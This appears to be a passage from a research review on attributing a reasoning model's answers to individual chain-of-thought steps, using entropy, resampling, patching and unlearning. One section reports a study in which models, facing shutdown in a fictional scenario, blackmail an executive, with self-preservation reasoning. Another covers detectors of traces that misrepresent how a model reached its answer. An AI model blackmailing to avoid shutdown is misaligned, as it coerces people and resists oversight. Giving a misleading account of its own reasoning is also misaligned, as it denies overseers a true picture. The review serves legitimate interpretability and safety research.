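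Wang and colleagues' main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the more successful attempts more probable. They let only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy contribute to the updates. Compared with training on every token, this raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 11.0 points on AIME 2025 and 7.7 on AIME 2024. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 and 5.2 points, and an 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Training on the other 80 percent of tokens gave much worse results. Changing the share from 20 percent to 10 or 50 also lowered performance.

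These gains show where training can usefully change a model, not what caused a given answer. An update changes the score of the token the model wrote in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The factor is 0.5 for a token at 50 percent and 0.01 for one at 99 percent. Training therefore has almost nothing to improve at a digit the model always copies correctly, even if the answer would be wrong without that digit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forking tokens help because they let the model explore different solutions during training.

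### Information gain for each step

Answer entropy is closer to what an attribution needs. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, study how much information each step adds about the final answer. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), they also warn that a high-entropy step can be either a real fork in the reasoning or noise from a task the model never learned properly. They add that low-entropy steps may anchor later reasoning, for instance by marking where the useful computation ends.

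The same paper describes a method by Xi Wang and colleagues for deciding when a model can stop reasoning. They found the token entropies within the reasoning trace uninformative, so they used the entropy of the first answer token instead. This supports using answer entropy as a sign that the model has settled on an answer, although the entropy does not identify which step settled it.

Information gain has done poorly at a harder task, detecting traces that misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on four datasets with human labels. The Information Gain detector, which tracks token probabilities, was right in 42 to 53 percent of cases. That is close to chance, because a coin toss should average 50 percent on a yes/no task whatever the mix of labels,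 although the paper's random classifier scored only 36 to 43 percent.

### Entropy against random selection

If entropy identifies the reasoning steps that matter, a model should still answer correctly from a trace cut down to those steps. Several groups have reported success with shortened traces, but they disagree about which steps to keep. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2026) removed up to 80 percent of the low-entropy steps on 50 problems without losing accuracy, while Huang and colleagues found that discarding high-entropy tokens could improve accuracy. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026) notes that, of the studies it reviews, only *Making Slow Thinking Faster* compared its method with random removal.

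The researchers ran that comparison on six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, with up to 120 billion parameters. The tasks were four sets of math problems, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond's science questions. Each model wrote eight traces per problem, and the researchers discarded any that did not finish within 16,384 tokens. They ranked the sentences by mean token entropy, kept between 1 and 90 percent of the trace in its original order, and made the model answer immediately. They measured accuracy relative to accuracy with the full trace.

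On AIME 2025, with at least half of the trace removed, gpt-oss-20b kept 78 to 90 percent of its full-trace performance when the remaining sentences were chosen at random. It kept 40 to 79 percent when they were the lowest-entropy sentences and 60 to 89 percent when they were the highest-entropy ones. The next table shows relative accuracy averaged over all levels of compression, with the entropy results given as differences from random selection.

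| Model | AIME 2025: random | Low entropy | High entropy | ZebraLogic: random | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.001 | −0.080 | 0.950 | −0.045 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | +0.011 | −0.064 | 0.951 | −0.043 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.777 | −0.001 | −0.082 | 0.936 | −0.016 | −0.018 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.914 | −0.124 | −0.056 | 0.973 | −0.022 | −0.013 |
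| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.129 | −0.060 | 0.876 | −0.026 | −0.052 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.023 | −0.082 | 0.888 | +0.016 | −0.027 |

Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, low-entropy selection beat random selection by 0.01 or more in seven, and never by more than 0.02. At its worst, it trailed random selection by 0.14. The test could detect a better signal. For the small Gemma model, keeping the sentences with the largest share of numbers beat random selection by 0.05 to 0.16 on the three AIME sets.

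Redundancy probably explains why random selection does so well. If a trace mentions an intermediate result four times, a random 30 percent of its sentences has about a 76 percent chance of including at least one mention. Low-entropy selection may waste space on repetition, because a sentence that restates an earlier one is easy to predict.

The two findings could both be correct, because *Making Slow Thinking Faster* used DeepSeek models for its 50 problems and none of the six models here belongs to that family. The researchers do not describe removing statements of the answer from the trace, so some of the retained accuracy may come from sentences in which the model had already stated the answer.

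### Numbers and patched activations

Entropy appeared to work when used to select single tokens instead of sentences. On the AIME problems, keeping the lowest-entropy tokens clearly beat random selection for the Qwen3 and Gemma models, though not for gpt-oss. The advantage mostly disappeared on the non-mathematical tasks.

The researchers suspected that numbers were a confound, because they carry much of the content in mathematics and also tend to have low entropy. Once the context calls for a digit, the model has few options. They tried keeping only numbers, and keeping only low-entropy tokens that were not numbers, and both did far worse on mathematics than ordinary low-entropy selection. This alone does not support their explanation, because both selections left the model with almost unreadable text. In one example, which asked for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive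 integers, a tenth of the trace chosen by low entropy led to the correct answer, 27. The other two selections led to 729, even though the numbers-only text contained "27" several times.

The researchers used activation patching to separate a token's content from the readability of the text around it. They ran the model on the full trace, saved its activations at the tokens they meant to keep, and inserted those activations when they ran it on the shortened trace. The table shows how much of the trace each method had to keep to maintain 90 percent of full accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

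| Tokens kept | Without patching | With patching |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Full trace | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, excluding numbers | Full trace | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

With patching, low-entropy selection still beat random selection, but removing the numbers more than reversed its advantage. This is strong evidence that the method worked because of the numbers rather than the low entropy. On GPQA-Diamond, where numbers matter less, every method did about as well as random selection.

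The patching result gives less information about which tokens caused the answer. A late token's activation can carry information from all earlier tokens, so nine percent of the tokens may be enough because they summarise the rest. Accordingly, the researchers conclude that task information is spread over the whole trace. But not every position works as a summary. On AIME 2025, patching newlines and sentence endings did much worse than patching random tokens.

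### Resampling a sentence

A more direct test is to change a sentence and let the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

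They first forced the model to answer 100 times before and after each sentence, and measured the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. Calculations had the largest effects. They then generated 100 complete continuations from each position and compared those that kept the original sentence S with those that replaced it by a sentence T with a different meaning:

importance(S) = D( P(answer | T, where T differs in meaning from S) ‖ P(answer | S) ).

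Planning sentences and expressions of doubt scored highest on this measure, called counterfactual importance, and calculations scored lower. The third row of the opening table explains the reversal. A calculation changes what the model would say if interrupted, but its result usually follows from the method the model has already chosen. A smaller model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern.

One trace concerned the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. The model first allowed four binary digits for each of the five symbols, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. The model reached it after deciding, in the thirteenth sentence, to convert the number to decimal instead. Continuations from that sentence were far more accurate than continuations from the one before. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence did not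 show this improvement, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

In these experiments, token entropy and intervention broadly agree. Words such as "wait" and "suppose" have high token entropy and are typical of sentences with high counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues also found that when the model regenerated a sentence, it more often changed the meaning if the original expressed planning or doubt. This agreement is between kinds of sentence, so it does not establish that the more uncertain of two planning sentences matters more.

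Intervention methods do not agree perfectly with each other either. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measured how the predictions of later sentences changed. These effects correlated with the resampling effects in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences close together. Blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state, while resampling is noisy. An answer rate near 50 percent estimated from 100 continuations has a standard error of 5 points, and the estimate is worse if only a few of the replacements differ in meaning.

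### Steps that come back

Replacing a sentence may not remove its content, because the model can write the same thing later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) measures this as resilience, the number of times one must intervene before the content stops reappearing. The paper then recomputes a sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears again.

The researchers used a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that a company will shut it down and finds emails revealing an executive's affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Under the ordinary measure, all kinds of sentence had similar importance. After the correction, plans stood out as more important, while statements of self-preservation had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Those statements were also the easiest to eliminate, typically taking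 one to four attempts.

The correction's weakness is that it selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A model that has turned away from blackmail for some other reason will not write a blackmail plan, so continuations without a plan would contain less blackmail even if the original sentence had no effect. Because the correction observes whether a plan appears instead of controlling it, it probably exaggerates the importance of plans more than that of self-preservation.

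The choice of replacement text matters as much here as the removal method does elsewhere. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences resampled from the model at the insertion point had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail traces, 24.5 percent of handwritten insertions had no effect on the text immediately around them, compared with 11.4 percent of resampled ones. A weak response to an artificial edit is therefore poor evidence that a step does not matter.

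Some influences are spread across many reasoning steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 traces that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They copied progressively longer parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the trace, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the word "wait" 30 percent less common, so it changed how often the model reconsidered. A search for the sentence with the largest drop in answer entropy would miss this kind of influence.

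### Removing sets of steps

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, report that changing a single token or step often has no measurable effect. They therefore look for a small set of steps that is enough to reach the answer. These steps must lead to the correct answer in at least four of five attempts and form a text to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability.

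The experiments used five models and two collections of mathematical problems. Steps were removed one at a time in an order set by gradients, by a separate language model acting as judge, or at random. The gradient order left 18 to 31 percent of the steps, the random order 22 to 33 percent and the judge's order 31 to 43 percent. The gradient order left the fewest steps in nine of ten settings, but on average it left only 2.5 percentage points fewer than the random order, so random selection was again a strong baseline. The similar sizes of the remaining sets also suggest that a trace often contains several different sufficient sets of steps, in which case no single step is indispensable.

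Before the search, Nikankin and colleagues removed any step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it. For the smallest model, only 726 of 2,169 correct traces in the larger collection still led to the right answer after this removal. This strengthens the concern that accuracy on shortened traces in the July test may have depended partly on whether a sentence giving the answer was kept.

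They also trained small classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether a step was removable. The classifiers were right about 80 percent of the time, even before the model had written any later steps. The judge, which saw only the text, was right no more than 60 percent of the time. The activations therefore contain information that would help locate important steps, but this does not show that token entropy does too.

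### Unlearning a step

Interventional step credit, which Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoids changing the text at all. The method takes the trace up to a step and asks the model for its answer a at that point. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the step less likely, while keeping other predictions close to the original. If h is the text before the step, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the average log-probabilities per token of the answer before and after the adjustment, the step's credit is

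c = |ℓ(a | h) − ℓ′(a | h)|.

The model writes no later sentences, so none can restore the missing content. However, the absolute value does not show whether the step supported or opposed the answer. The score also concerns the answer the model would have given before the step, which makes it an awkward measure for a step that overturns that answer.

On 50 correct traces, removing the steps with the least credit generally preserved accuracy better than removing those with the lowest entropy, especially when the researchers removed many steps. They excluded the step that gave the final answer. But they describe no random baseline, and entropy is a weak baseline given the July result.

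A separate unlearning test is more convincing. Unlearning high-credit steps changed the model's answers far more often than unlearning low-credit steps, while accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar in both cases. General damage to the model therefore does not explain the difference, although damage to closely related skills might. Li and colleagues also used the scores in training and shortened responses by up to 62 percent. As with the forking tokens, this is better evidence that the scores are useful for training than that they attribute answers correctly.

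### What the measurements cost

The table compares the extra work needed for a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*.

| Method | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | Almost none, since the model already computes the probabilities |
| Forced answers | 14,400 short answers |
| Resampling | Up to 14,400 complete continuations |
| Blocking attention | 144 runs over the trace |
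| Gradients between steps | 144 backward passes, plus the removal tests |
| Interventional step credit | 144 separate parameter adjustments |

If the continuations average half the length of the trace, resampling generates about 30 million tokens to explain 4,208 tokens. Macar and colleagues call the amount of computation the main limitation of their approach and consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. Li and colleagues reduce the computation needed for step credit by scoring 1,000 traces and training a separate model to predict which steps have high credit.

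Estimating answer entropy takes about as much compute as estimating a divergence, because both can be computed from the same generated answers. The divergence also registers steps that replace one confident answer with another. Token entropy takes less compute, but it did no better than chance at choosing sentences.

Token entropy could still help an analyst choose which passages to test. It limits a token's average effect on finished traces, so an analyst measuring that effect can skip passages where the model had no real alternatives. Shen and colleagues do something similar when they choose which tokens to examine inside a model. They discard tokens with very low entropy, then replace each remaining candidate and measure how the sentence and the following predictions change. Averaged over their four datasets, their detector of misleading traces was right 75.5 percent of the time with both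 signals, 69 percent with replacement effects alone and 65.5 percent with entropy alone. The comparison does not include randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't show how much entropy contributed to the 65.5 percent.
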